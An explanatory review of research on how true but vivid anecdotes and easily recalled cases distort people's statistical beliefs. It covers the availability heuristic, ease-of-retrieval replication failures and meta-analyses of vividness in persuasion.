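# How vivid anecdotes, identifiable victims and easily recalled cases distort statistical belief

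## What it means for a true example to mislead

People learn how common things are partly from counts and rates, such as the number of burglaries per thousand homes, and partly from single cases, such as a burglary next door. Since the 1970s, psychologists, later joined by economists and communication researchers, have studied how people combine the two. Much of this work starts from a suspicion that people give single cases too much weight, especially when the cases are told well. A case can be true in every detail and still mislead the listener about the cases nobody described.

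To find the error, a researcher has to compare how far one case moved a belief with how far it should have. Checking the facts won't reveal the error, because the story is true.

### The terms

An anecdote is a report of one case, while a statistic is a number that summarizes many cases, such as a rate or a share. The anecdotes discussed here are true, since false ones mislead for simpler reasons.

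*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) compares statistics and stories in online experiments. Participants had to guess whether a randomly selected review of a product was positive. For one product they got a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they got a single randomly selected review with a description of the reviewer's experience. In one of these, a diner called Justin has a rude waiter, waits a long time for sushi that falls apart on the plate, and resolves never to come back. The bare report that Justin's review was negative is an anecdote, and adding these qualitative details makes it a story.

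The base rate is how common something is in the whole relevant population. For the restaurant, it is the share of positive reviews among all its reviews. The 13 reviews give only a rough estimate of that share because the sample is so small, but random selection doesn't systematically favor positive or negative reviews.

Vividness is the degree to which information is concrete, detailed, rich in imagery or emotional, with its content held constant. "The fish was not fresh" and "the fish had gone grey and smelled like a harbour" describe the same fault, but the second is more vivid. Content is hard to hold constant because detail usually adds information. Other diners would probably also encounter stale fish and a rude waiter, so a reader can reasonably learn more from Justin's account than from the word "negative". Graeber and colleagues concede that no formula gives the correct inference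 from such a description.

Misleading emphasis is a choice of true content that predictably leaves the audience with a false belief, here about how frequent or typical something is. A clinic does this when it prints ten genuine letters from delighted patients and none from anybody else. *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses* describes patient testimonials that the businesses chose almost exclusively to make themselves look good, while acknowledging that some of the patients may really have improved.

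The definition deliberately leaves out intent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), an AI company's account of how its model Claude should behave, lists "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis" among the ways to create a false impression, but it treats deception as an attempt to create false beliefs. A speaker who chooses a striking case only because it is striking isn't attempting this, but can still leave the audience with a false statistical belief.

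### How far one case should move an estimate

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who took a drug, and the drug harmed 20 of them, or 2%. A reader who knows this then meets one more patient, chosen at random, whom the drug also harmed. The new case counts as much as any other single case, so the rate rises to 21 in 1,001, or about 2.1%.

Now suppose that after hearing this patient's story the reader puts the risk at 10%. How many extra harmed patients would justify that? Call the number k:

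(20 + k) / (1,000 + k) = 0.10, which gives k = 80 / 0.9 ≈ 89.

So the reader has treated one story as about 89 patients, every one of them harmed.

This calculation gives the story too much weight, because it assumes the reader met the patient by chance. A patient met at random is five times as likely to have been harmed if the true risk is 10% as if it is 2%, so meeting a harmed patient favours the higher figure by 5 to 1. Even then the estimate barely moves, because the 1,000 records favour 2% over 10% by roughly 10²² to 1. But a journalist who searches the same hospital for a harmed patient will find one whether the risk is 2% or 10%. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and the story should hardly move the estimate at all, because it shows only that harmed patients exist, which was already clear from the first 20.

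Aronson (2020), in *When I Use a Word . . . Anecdata*, recalls the political scientist Ray Wolfinger's saying that the plural of anecdote is data. By this arithmetic, Wolfinger was right as long as nobody chose the anecdotes for how they ended, as is the case with the hospital's 1,000 records. But someone has chosen most of the anecdotes that reach the public, and a speaker's selection can badly mislead people even when every anecdote is true.

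How much one random case should count also depends on what else the reader knows. If the hospital had only 50 records with one case of harm, again 2%, a second case would bring the estimate to 2 in 51, or 3.9%, nearly double. At the extreme there are no records. If every possible rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely, the best estimate is 50%, and a single random case should raise it to two thirds, a move of 16.7 percentage points. (People also err in the other direction from the 10% reader's critics: they can draw conclusions from a few cases about as firmly as from many, which is sample-size neglect.)

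Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested a case very close to that extreme in *Learning From False Stories*. Their 1,500 participants judged hypothetical companies, knowing that any share of positive analyst verdicts was equally likely, and then saw the verdict of one randomly drawn analyst. Once they learned that the verdict was about the company they were judging, their estimates had moved by 16.7 points on average, which is the correct amount. People can evidently give a single bare case about the right weight, at least on average and in a simple setting.

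When the same verdict came with a paragraph of reasons, participants moved 8.75 points further. As with Justin's sushi, it's hard to say whether this was a mistake, because a paragraph about a company's leadership might contain information useful to an investor. So for some companies, the experimenters told participants that the verdict was about a different company altogether. Participants then had no good reason to move at all, but they still moved 1.3 points after a bare verdict and 4.2 after a story. This distortion is small, but it can't be explained as sensible inference.

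The reader who jumped from 2% to 10% can reasonably defend the change only by distrusting the 2%. Doctors may fail to report harms, or the hospital may have stopped following its patients too early, and either problem can justify a higher estimate. But the higher estimate then rests on doubts about the records, and the story supports those doubts only if it bears on the records' quality, for instance because this patient's doctor never reported the reaction.

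### Belief, feeling and action

An anecdote can change a person's estimate of a probability, how much at risk they feel, or how willing they are to help somebody or take a precaution. Studies in this field measure all of these, often calling them all "risk perception", but a finding about one may not hold for the others.

*When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* gives the example of brain tumours. Most people would agree that they are extremely unlikely to get one. Without contradicting themselves, some of them still fear one, and some can easily picture the diagnosis and intuitively feel vulnerable.

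Feelings can also be a better guide than probability estimates to what people do. Liao, Wong and Fielding (2013), in *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination*, surveyed 505 students and employees at a Hong Kong university in two successive winters. Feeling at risk in the first winter predicted flu vaccination by the second better than judged probability did. In British data on cancer risk, *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception* found that people's numerical estimates were not significantly associated with their intentions to change their behaviour, whereas their feelings and more reflective judgments were. None of the measures robustly predicted actual change. A story may therefore matter a good deal even if it leaves people's estimates unchanged, and changing those estimates may have no visible consequences.

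A vivid example can change what people estimate, feel or do, but only the estimate can be plainly false. A person who puts a 2% risk at 10% is wrong, and the records show by how much. Fear of a brain tumour may be excessive or useless, but statistics can't prove it false. Someone who gives money for one named child and nothing for a thousand unnamed ones may come to regret the choice, but hasn't claimed anything false. So an experiment in which a story raises worry or donations is not by itself evidence that stories distort statistical belief.

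Estimates of probability also seem to be more stable measures than ratings of severity or feeling. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, varied the order of questions for 1,352 people. Answers about probability stayed the same whether they came before or after the questions about consequences, but ratings of severity and feeling moved toward the probability answers when the probability questions came first.

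### When an anecdote is good evidence

Anecdotes still have value, because one case is enough to prove that something can happen, sometimes beyond reasonable dispute.

Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four sorts of case in which a single patient can settle whether a drug did the harm:

- The drug itself turns up in the damaged tissue, as when a kidney stone consists almost entirely of the diuretic triamterene.
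- The injury has a location or pattern that points to the drug, such as mouth ulcers where a patient held an aspirin.
- A test on the patient reproduces the reaction, for instance a patch test with the drug under ultraviolet light, alongside proper controls.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches the one in the product.

Cases like these can also show how a harm comes about. Nicolau's syndrome, in which skin dies after an injection into muscle, results from a blocked blood vessel when the needle has gone into or beside an artery. A doctor can learn what to avoid from a few such cases without knowing how rare they are. Aronson and Hauben note that even where the cause needs no further proof, separate studies are still needed to measure the size of the risk.

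Sometimes anecdotes are the only evidence available. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best evidence available before withdrawal for 330 of the products, or 71%. The share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the later group had only 26 products. Regulators acted on these anecdotes, though they may not have been right every time. Still, when a drug may be destroying livers, waiting for a proper rate could harm more patients. Doctors often first report new diseases through case reports too, and *Advancing medicine one research note at a time* includes HIV/AIDS among its examples.

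Anecdotes of benefit are usually weaker evidence than anecdotes of harm with a clear physical trace. A patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered without it. *Chiropractic and children* also points out that a published success leaves out similar patients who did not recover, so a reader can't tell how often the treatment succeeds. The case may be good evidence that recovery is possible but almost no evidence of how likely it is.

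### Reading the effect sizes

Studies of anecdotes report results in several units. Most are effect sizes, which measure the size of a difference or association. A p-value indicates how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, and in a big enough sample even a trivial effect produces a tiny p-value. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls effect sizes the most important outcome of empirical studies, partly because later researchers can combine them.

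- The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation.
- The standardized difference d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.
- A standardized regression weight is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted outcome changes when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the other factors in the model stay fixed.
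- Partial eta squared is the share of variation in an outcome that one factor explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain; the conventional marks are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14.
- Percentage points are the plain difference between two percentages, so a move from 2% to 10% is 8 points, even though the risk has grown fivefold.
- A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies.
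- Preregistration means that researchers put their hypotheses, sample size and analysis on record before they collect the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

The first two units, d and r, convert into each other. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 corresponds to an r of about 0.10, 0.24 or 0.37, so a small-looking r can be a respectable effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the higher-scoring group is above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. None of these standardized units measures whether people's beliefs became more accurate. To measure that, a study has to collect estimates in percentages and compare them with a known rate.

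## Judging how common something is by what comes to mind

Most people who wonder how often a drug does harm have no hospital records to consult and must answer from memory. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is now known as the availability heuristic.

### From the question to the estimate

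Tversky and Kahneman give the example of someone estimating the divorce rate in a town by thinking of divorces among their acquaintances. They judge divorce to be common if several come to mind at once and rare if they struggle to think of one. They may be going by the number of divorces they recall or by how easy it feels to recall them.

People may not even need to search their memory to judge how many examples they could recall. In one experiment, participants had seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of another category they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the number of examples people actually named.

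The heuristic usually works, because common things tend to leave more memories than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency affects what a person remembers. Someone whose friends are mostly newly married has few divorces to recall, and a bitter court battle may stay in memory longer than a quiet separation. Even a person who perfectly recalls seven divorces can infer little about the town's yearly total without knowing roughly what share of the town their acquaintances make up. Memory is therefore better suited to ranking things by frequency than to estimating their numbers.

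People can make the same kind of error about things they have to construct rather than remember. Tversky and Kahneman showed 54 people two patterns of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two. A path runs from top to bottom through one cross in each row. Forty-six people thought the first pattern had more paths, and the median estimates were 40 and 18. Both patterns have 512 paths, since 8³ = 2⁹, but paths through the first are shorter and easier to picture.

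### Letters and famous names

In the best-known experiment, 152 participants judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V each occur more often as the first or the third letter of English words of three or more letters. All five are more common in third place. A typical text has twice as many words with K third as words that start with K. But it's much easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the participants chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third.

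This result fits the availability heuristic but can also be explained without it. Tversky and Kahneman took their five letters from the eight consonants that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. Someone who believes that consonants are generally more common in first place would do reasonably well on the dozen or so outside that group, but would get all five of these wrong without trying to recall any words.

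The experiment with famous names is stronger evidence, because the experimenters controlled everything the participants had to judge. Participants heard a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men; others reversed the sexes. One group then wrote down the names they remembered, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Famous names made up 49% of the list but 59% of the names recalled. A separate group of 99 judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

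Carelessness can't explain this. With 19 names against 20, people guessing at random would be wrong about half the time, but 81% of these listeners were wrong. They were in much the same position as someone who hears true anecdotes. Every name really was on the list and was heard for the same length of time, yet most listeners came away with a false belief about the proportions.

### The number of examples or the ease of finding them

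Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, pointed out two possible explanations for the famous-names result. Listeners may have noticed that the famous names came to mind easily, or they may have remembered more of them. The second explanation is less surprising, since any judgment from memory must depend on what a person remembers.

To separate the two, Schwarz and colleagues needed a task in which recalling more examples would feel harder. They asked 40 female students in Germany to describe either six or twelve times they had behaved assertively, or six or twelve times they had behaved unassertively. Pretests had shown that most people could easily produce eight or nine examples but found it very hard to get beyond ten. The students then rated themselves on a ten-point scale, where higher numbers meant more assertive.

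Students rated themselves as less assertive after recalling twelve examples of their own assertive behavior than after recalling six, with average ratings of 5.2 and 6.3. With unassertive examples, ratings rose from 5.2 after six to 6.2 after twelve. If the students had gone by content, twelve assertive examples would have made them feel more assertive than six. They apparently reasoned instead that if examples were so hard to find, the behavior couldn't be typical of them.

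The evidence for this pattern was weak (p = 0.071), but the pattern appeared again in a second experiment with 158 students (p < 0.02). Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether people asked for twelve examples had run out of good ones. Independent judges found the last two examples on the long lists at least as clear as the last two on the short lists. In a third experiment, described by Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), participants who could blame their difficulty on distracting music rated themselves as more assertive after twelve examples than after six. This is the expected result if they had stopped treating the difficulty as information about themselves.

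Many researchers took up the method. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave failed studies unpublished, might account for up to a third of it. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect. One possible explanation for the rest is the content of what people recall, since those who struggle for a twelfth example of being assertive may start thinking of times when they weren't.

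Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalyzes the same data and reaches a much harsher conclusion. Small studies are imprecise, so they reach statistical significance only when they happen to find a large effect. If journals publish mainly significant results, published small studies will show larger effects than big ones. Analysts can fit a line to this relationship and extend it to estimate the result of a study with no sampling error. Weingarten and Hutchinson used this method and got correlations of about 0.10 or 0.19, depending on the shape of the line. Replication Index gave larger studies more weight and got 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to 0.052. The earlier estimates depended heavily on seven results from samples of fewer than ten people, six of them from a single dissertation that had split 198 children into tiny groups.

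Replication Index acknowledges that a few large samples strongly influence the new estimate, so the reanalysis alone doesn't settle the matter. Direct replications are more convincing. Replication Index reports that Yeager and colleagues repeated the assertiveness experiment in 2019 with 1,325 people and found no significant effect (p = 0.25). Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer also failed to reproduce the effect in 2021, with 661 participants. They had already run three studies of whether ease of recall affects eyewitnesses' confidence, and also found no effect. In three of their four studies, the harder task felt harder to participants, so a failed manipulation can't explain all the failures.

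The feeling of ease may still affect other judgments. People have fairly settled views of their own assertiveness, and Replication Index suggests that ease may matter more where they know little. In one set of studies that it describes as relatively strong, people rated a shop as cheaper after recalling a few low-priced products than after recalling many. But such results need large preregistered replications, and for now there is little reason to believe that the feeling of ease generally drives judgments. The famous-names result still holds, because people remembering more of the famous names is enough to explain it without that feeling.

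### Judged causes of death

The availability heuristic became influential partly because it seemed to explain errors about real dangers. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans how many people die of causes ranging from botulism to heart disease. Some participants estimated yearly deaths from 41 causes, while others saw 106 pairs of causes and chose the more likely cause of death in each. Their choices were right 73.7% of the time. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) gave the same pairs to 45 students in Germany, who were right 71.2% of the time. Both groups knew a good deal about which causes kill more people, but they still made many mistakes.

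Lichtenstein and colleagues found that participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Participants also judged some causes far more frequent than others that killed about as many people. Motor vehicle accidents killed about 1.5 times as many Americans as diabetes, but students put the ratio at about 350 on average.

The explanation was availability. If people remember about as many deaths from a rare cause as from a common one, their estimates for the two will be too close together. If they remember dramatic deaths better than quiet ones, they will overestimate deaths from accidents relative to deaths from diabetes. The possible sources of error listed by Lichtenstein and colleagues included uneven exposure to the causes of death and how easy those causes are to remember or imagine. Participants who were told to avoid these influences still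 couldn't correct their answers.

Newspapers are an obvious source of uneven exposure. In discussing the common view that coverage shapes people's sense of risk, Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, who compared newspaper coverage with people's judgments of how common different causes of death are. But a match between coverage and judgment can't establish that the press caused the errors. Editors and readers may both be more interested in murder than in diabetes, and both have some idea of what really kills people.

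### How random error produces the same pattern

Lichtenstein and colleagues didn't measure how many deaths people could recall, and availability was an explanation after the fact. Hertwig and colleagues, following an argument by Gigerenzer and Fiedler, point out that people can overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones without any bias in memory. The pattern can be regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other.

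Suppose three causes kill 10, 1,000 and 100,000 people a year, and none is more vivid or memorable than the others. Six people estimate the yearly deaths from each cause. For each one, four people know the right figure, and the other two mix up the causes, with one person giving each of the two wrong figures.

| True deaths | People who say 10 | People who say 1,000 | People who say 100,000 | Average estimate |
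|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10,000 |

The average here is the geometric mean, which Lichtenstein and colleagues also used. It averages the powers of ten, which for the rarest cause are 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5. Their average is 2, so the group's average estimate is 10², or 100. The group has underestimated the most common cause tenfold and overestimated the rarest tenfold, simply because anyone who is wrong about the rarest can only guess too high.

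Reading down the columns gives the opposite result. Six people said 10, but the true figures for the causes they were judging average 100, so low estimates were too low. By the same calculation, high estimates were too high. Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal in their German data. When they grouped the answers by the true number of deaths, people seemed to overestimate rare causes, but grouping the same answers by the estimate made people seem to underestimate them.

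Only some kinds of random error produce this pattern. If people had overestimated and underestimated each true figure by the same factors, equally often, the averages in the right-hand column would have been correct. The pattern appears when people confuse one cause with another or, when unsure, shift their estimates toward a middling number. Both seem plausible when students estimate deaths from 41 causes. The two curves that Hertwig and colleagues fitted weren't perfect mirror images, so regression may not explain everything. The researchers suggest that the rest could come from a reluctance to write down very large numbers.

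Regression can't explain the error about cars and diabetes. Random confusion pulls average estimates closer together, so it should shrink a true ratio of 1.5, not increase it to 350. The German students even got the order wrong. Diabetes killed about 21,800 Germans a year and motor vehicle accidents about 8,000, but the students' median estimates were 400 and 13,500. Uneven memory is a plausible explanation for why they thought the rarer cause was much more common.

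It's less clear that drama explains the difference. The same students were nearly right about homicide (800 deaths a year, against a median estimate of 1,000) and lightning (7 deaths, against an estimate of 10). They underestimated deaths by fire by more than half and deaths by drowning about tenfold, though both are dramatic ways to die. Pachur (2024) revisits the claims of Lichtenstein and colleagues and states the conclusion in the subtitle of *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*.

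### Remembered deaths against a general sense of frequency

Hertwig and colleagues then tested availability directly. They asked one group of people how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances, and used the totals to predict other people's choices. If the group recalled three times as many deaths from one cause as from another, the researchers predicted that about 75% of participants would choose the first as the more common cause of death, before a small adjustment for random error.

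The rival account was that people keep a rough running tally of how often things happen, without trying to, and that their judgments regress somewhat toward the mean. Hertwig and colleagues set the amount of regression at 10%, based on earlier estimates by students:

regressed frequency = true frequency − 0.1 × (true frequency − mean frequency).

With a mean of 1,000 deaths, the figure for a cause that kills 100 people becomes 190, and the figure for one that kills 5,000 becomes 4,600. The predicted share of people choosing the more common cause is then 4,600 / (4,600 + 190), or 96%.

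Hertwig and colleagues tested these predictions on the causes of death, and on types of cancer and infectious diseases, where participants judged the number of new cases. Across 736 pairs, the two accounts did almost equally well. Predictions from recalled cases typically missed the actual share of choices by 19.8 percentage points, and predictions from regressed frequency by 20.5. A third account, in which people go by how familiar a risk's name is, missed by 26.6. The researchers measured familiarity by mentions in German newspapers and, in one study, by how quickly people recognized the name. Neither measure is quite the feeling of ease that Schwarz and colleagues meant, but the result doesn't support their idea.

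Regressed frequency and recalled cases tied overall but have different strengths. In 199 of the pairs, most participants chose the rarer risk. Regressed frequency cannot predict this, because shrinking every figure toward the same mean leaves their order unchanged. Recalled cases correctly predicted a wrong majority in 162 of those pairs, which is good evidence that people sometimes judge by the cases they remember. But recalled cases also predicted a wrong majority in 74 pairs where most people were right. Hertwig and colleagues could predict a person's choices from that person's own memories for only 24% of pairs, since many participants knew nobody with either disease. People presumably use remembered cases when they have some and fall back on a vaguer sense of frequency when they don't.

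Remembered cases also matched actual frequencies better than the availability heuristic's reputation suggests. Lichtenstein and colleagues had assumed that the number of deaths people recall is largely independent of how many occur. In the German data, recalled and actual numbers had a rank correlation (a correlation between positions in two rankings) of 0.77 for causes of death, 0.61 for cancers and 0.43 for infections. The figures for newspaper mentions were 0.74, 0.44 and 0.23.

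Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this is because people remember nearly every death in their own circle, whether the cause was a plane crash or a heart attack. That sample is small, but nobody picked the cases for their interest, as editors do when they choose which deaths to report. Even so, newspaper mentions predicted people's choices between cancers slightly better than recalled cases did, though they predicted choices between infections much worse. How much people rely on the news may therefore depend on which risks they are judging.

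## Whether vivid wording persuades by itself

Many people assume that concrete, colourful wording makes a case more persuasive. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, describe this as a common belief among marketing practitioners. If they're right, a writer could distort readers' beliefs without changing the facts. Testing this requires separating the wording from everything else that tends to come with a vivid story, which many experiments haven't done.

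### Why vivid information should weigh more

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross made the best-known case for the idea in their book *Human Inference* (1980). They called information vivid if it tends to hold our attention and excite the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, or close to us in time, in space or to the senses. This definition covers more than wording. An accident in the reader's own street is more vivid than one abroad, but it is also a different fact, which may be better evidence of the reader's own risk.

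Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, list the mechanisms that Nisbett and Ross proposed. People pay more attention to vivid information, think about it more and go over it later, so it comes to mind more readily when they make a judgment. Someone who relies on the availability heuristic would then overestimate how common such cases are.

Even when vivid wording shifts people's judgments, better memory may not be the reason. Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis reported in 1986 that vivid presentation improved people's recall and shifted their judgments, but that the better recall didn't account for the shift.

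### The missing effect and the belief in it

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the vividness effect to be "weak if existent at all". Some of the experiments were poor tests, such as those that compared a video with a printed text. Smith and Shaffer point out that poor tests can explain why researchers found no effect, but not why some found pallid messages significantly more persuasive than vivid ones.

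Taylor and Thompson also suggested that vividness might matter mainly when several things compete for a person's attention. A newspaper reader can skip a dull report, whereas participants in an experiment usually have one message in front of them and know they should read it.

Taylor and Thompson, with Rebecca Collins and Joanne Wood, published two experiments in 1988 that investigated why people believe in the vividness effect when it is so hard to find. According to Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016), vividness raised people's ratings of how persuasive a message was but didn't change their attitudes. On this account, the effect is an illusion that arises because people notice that a message is striking and assume it must be convincing.

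But the evidence that attitudes did not change is weak. Blondé and Girandola's data include one experiment from this paper, with 33 students and an effect on attitudes of d = −0.11. The standard error of 0.34 gives a 95% interval from about −0.78 to 0.56, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The finding about ratings is still a useful warning that readers who call a story powerful may not have changed their minds.

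### Pooling 43 experiments

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a more or less vivid message, then measured their attitudes, their intentions to act as the message recommended, or both. The more vivid messages were more persuasive on average, with d = 0.31 for attitudes (95% interval 0.18 to 0.43) and 0.39 for intentions (0.23 to 0.56). The stated total of 7,575 participants is too high because it adds the attitude and intention samples, which counts people twice in the 17 experiments that measured both.

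A few extreme results account for much of these effects. Without them, the averages fall to 0.17 and 0.22, a little over half their original size. Blondé and Girandola still describe their findings as unchanged because both averages remain statistically significant. When they instead removed experiments with fewer than 35 people per group, the averages were 0.22 and 0.32.

There are also signs of publication bias. Blondé and Girandola plotted each effect against its precision, and the plots were lopsided in the way such bias tends to produce. A formal test for this pattern narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), so they concluded that publication bias was unlikely. That seems too generous, because such tests often miss real bias with only a few dozen studies, and both results lean in the same direction as the plots. They also left out experiments that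 reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which probably raised their estimate.

The effects varied a great deal from one experiment to another, and some features of the experiments seemed to explain part of the variation:

- Vividness had larger effects in experiments where people recalled more of the message, but only eight experiments provided this comparison for attitudes and four for intentions.
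- It changed attitudes more where people had more positive thoughts about the message (six experiments), while the total number of thoughts made no clear difference.
- It also changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as HIV testing (26 experiments).
- Its effect on intentions was larger among older participants (six experiments).

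The result for positive topics fits the availability-valence hypothesis, which Kisielius and Sternthal proposed in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986) to explain why vividness often has no effect but sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. They suggested that vividness brings more information to mind, and that the outcome depends on how favourable this information is. A vivid advertisement that reminds people of a product's faults should therefore do worse than a dull one. But all of these patterns come from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, so they point to possible causes, not established ones.

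How reliably vivid wording persuades matters more to a writer than its average effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed the 37 attitude results and found an average correlation of 0.15, equivalent to a d of about 0.30. Their 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the effect would fall in most similar future studies, ran from −0.17 to 0.44. Vivid wording could therefore make a message less persuasive in the next experiment, as it had in eight of the 37.

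Vivid messages may still be persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that they compared two versions of a message, and the difference would be small if both were very persuasive. Vividness even has a fairly large effect relative to the 30 choices they examined, such as whether to use humor, for which the median correlation was 0.10.

### What else changes in a vivid message

Blondé and Girandola counted twelve ways that experimenters had made messages vivid. Some changed the words, others added a picture, and others replaced general information with a testimonial or a case history. The largest effect on attitudes (d = 1.82) came from comparing text with animated graphics, and the next largest (1.52) from comparing neutral information with a testimonial. The largest effect on intentions (2.22) came from comparing a personal story with statistics.

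Studies that add pictures or replace statistics with testimonials are poor tests of wording. A picture can show things that the text leaves out. Replacing a statistic with a testimonial changes the number of cases as well as the style, and *The narrative bias revisited* (Betsch, Haase and colleagues, 2015) notes that single cases can bias risk judgments even when a base rate is also given. In Blondé and Girandola's data, testimonials had larger effects on intentions than other kinds of vividness, although only five experiments tested this.

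Blondé and Girandola describe five of the experiments simply as comparing abstract with concrete words, language or messages. The effects on attitudes were 0.33, 0.30, 0.26, −0.11 and −0.46. All except the −0.11 were statistically significant, so wording does seem to matter sometimes, but not always in the direction the writer wants. O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures give even less support for an effect of language intensity, which is closely related to vividness. Across 15 comparisons of more and less intense language, the average correlation with persuasion was 0.018, with a 95% interval from −0.043 to 0.079.

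### How colourful detail can backfire

The −0.46 comes from Frey and Eagly's *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages* (1993), which tested the idea that vividness matters when people are free to ignore a message. Participants received messages on two social issues, either seemingly in passing or with instructions to pay attention. Those told to pay attention remembered the vivid and plain versions equally well and found them equally persuasive. When the message came seemingly in passing, the vivid version was less memorable and less persuasive, the opposite of what Frey and Eagly had expected. They concluded that the colourful language had interfered with people's grasp of the main point.

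One of Smith and Shaffer's messages argued that airlines shouldn't publicize terrorist threats, because terrorists want publicity. The vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". The researchers suggest that this image worked against the argument, since a passenger who pictures a fanatic ready to die would probably want to hear about the threat.

To test this explanation, Smith and Shaffer wrote vivid messages whose images either supported the argument or had little to do with it. In their first experiment, 45 students read about the dangers of smoking, drinking and being overweight. Those who read a pallid version and those who read a vivid version with irrelevant images later recalled the same number of arguments on average, 4.2. Those who read a vivid version with relevant images recalled 6.5.

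The second experiment was again about terrorist threats and tested both strong and weak arguments on 288 students. Readers who take in a message properly should agree much more with strong arguments than with weak ones. On a nine-point scale, this gap was 2.6 points with relevant images, 2.1 with pallid wording and 1.2 with irrelevant images. In the whole sample, only the difference between the two vivid versions was clearly significant. Among students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking less, both vivid versions also differed significantly from the pallid one. However, the difference between these students' responses and the others' fell short of significance, so this part of the result needs replication.

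If the explanation is right, distraction makes a good argument less persuasive but may make a bad one more persuasive, because readers are less likely to notice its weaknesses. Weak arguments averaged 4.1 with irrelevant images and 3.7 with pallid wording, a difference in the expected direction. Blondé and Girandola found no significant difference between experiments with relevant and irrelevant vivid details, so irrelevance probably explains some of the failures but not the general inconsistency in results.

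### One accident in two versions

Suppose a newspaper can report the same drink-driving accident in either of these ways:

| Pallid version | Vivid version | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| A man drove home after four pints of beer. | A man drove home with four pints of beer sloshing in his stomach. | Only the imagery |
| He braked too late and hit another car at 50 km/h. | He stamped on the brake too late and slammed into another car at 50 km/h. | Mostly the imagery, since both versions give the speed |
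| The other driver broke her leg. | The other driver's shin bone tore through her jeans. | The imagery and the injury, which is now an open fracture |
| An ambulance arrived after 40 minutes. | Her two small daughters listened to her scream for 40 minutes until an ambulance arrived. | The imagery, her pain and the presence of her children |

If readers of the vivid version took drink-driving more seriously, they might be responding to a worse accident. A fair test would mention the open fracture, the screaming and the daughters in both versions, and keep the length, the source and any photograph the same. Even then, "slammed" may suggest a more violent collision than "hit", so the experimenter should ask both groups how bad the accident was. If their answers differ, the wording has changed what readers believe happened.

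Smith and Shaffer's messages don't quite pass this test. Their pallid text says that alcohol slows reactions and so makes an accident more likely. The vivid text with relevant images warns of "a high risk of bloody, bone-crushing accidents", which adds that the risk is high and the injuries are severe.

Both versions in the table describe one accident, so a comparison between them can't be confused with a comparison between one case and many. A fuller experiment would add a plain and a vivid version of a statistic about all drink-driving accidents in a year. Each of the four groups would read one version, then estimate how many of every 1,000 drunken journeys end in an injury. If vividness distorts statistical belief by itself, it should shift the estimates of people who read the statistic as well as those who read about the single accident.

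Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011), in *Who Believes the Hype?*, came closer than most to a fair test. They gave all participants the same detailed financial statements and analyst forecasts for a company, along with news flashes in either vivid or pallid language. Some participants held positions that would gain if the company did well, while others had bet against it. All participants forecast the company's earnings growth and earned more money for accurate forecasts.

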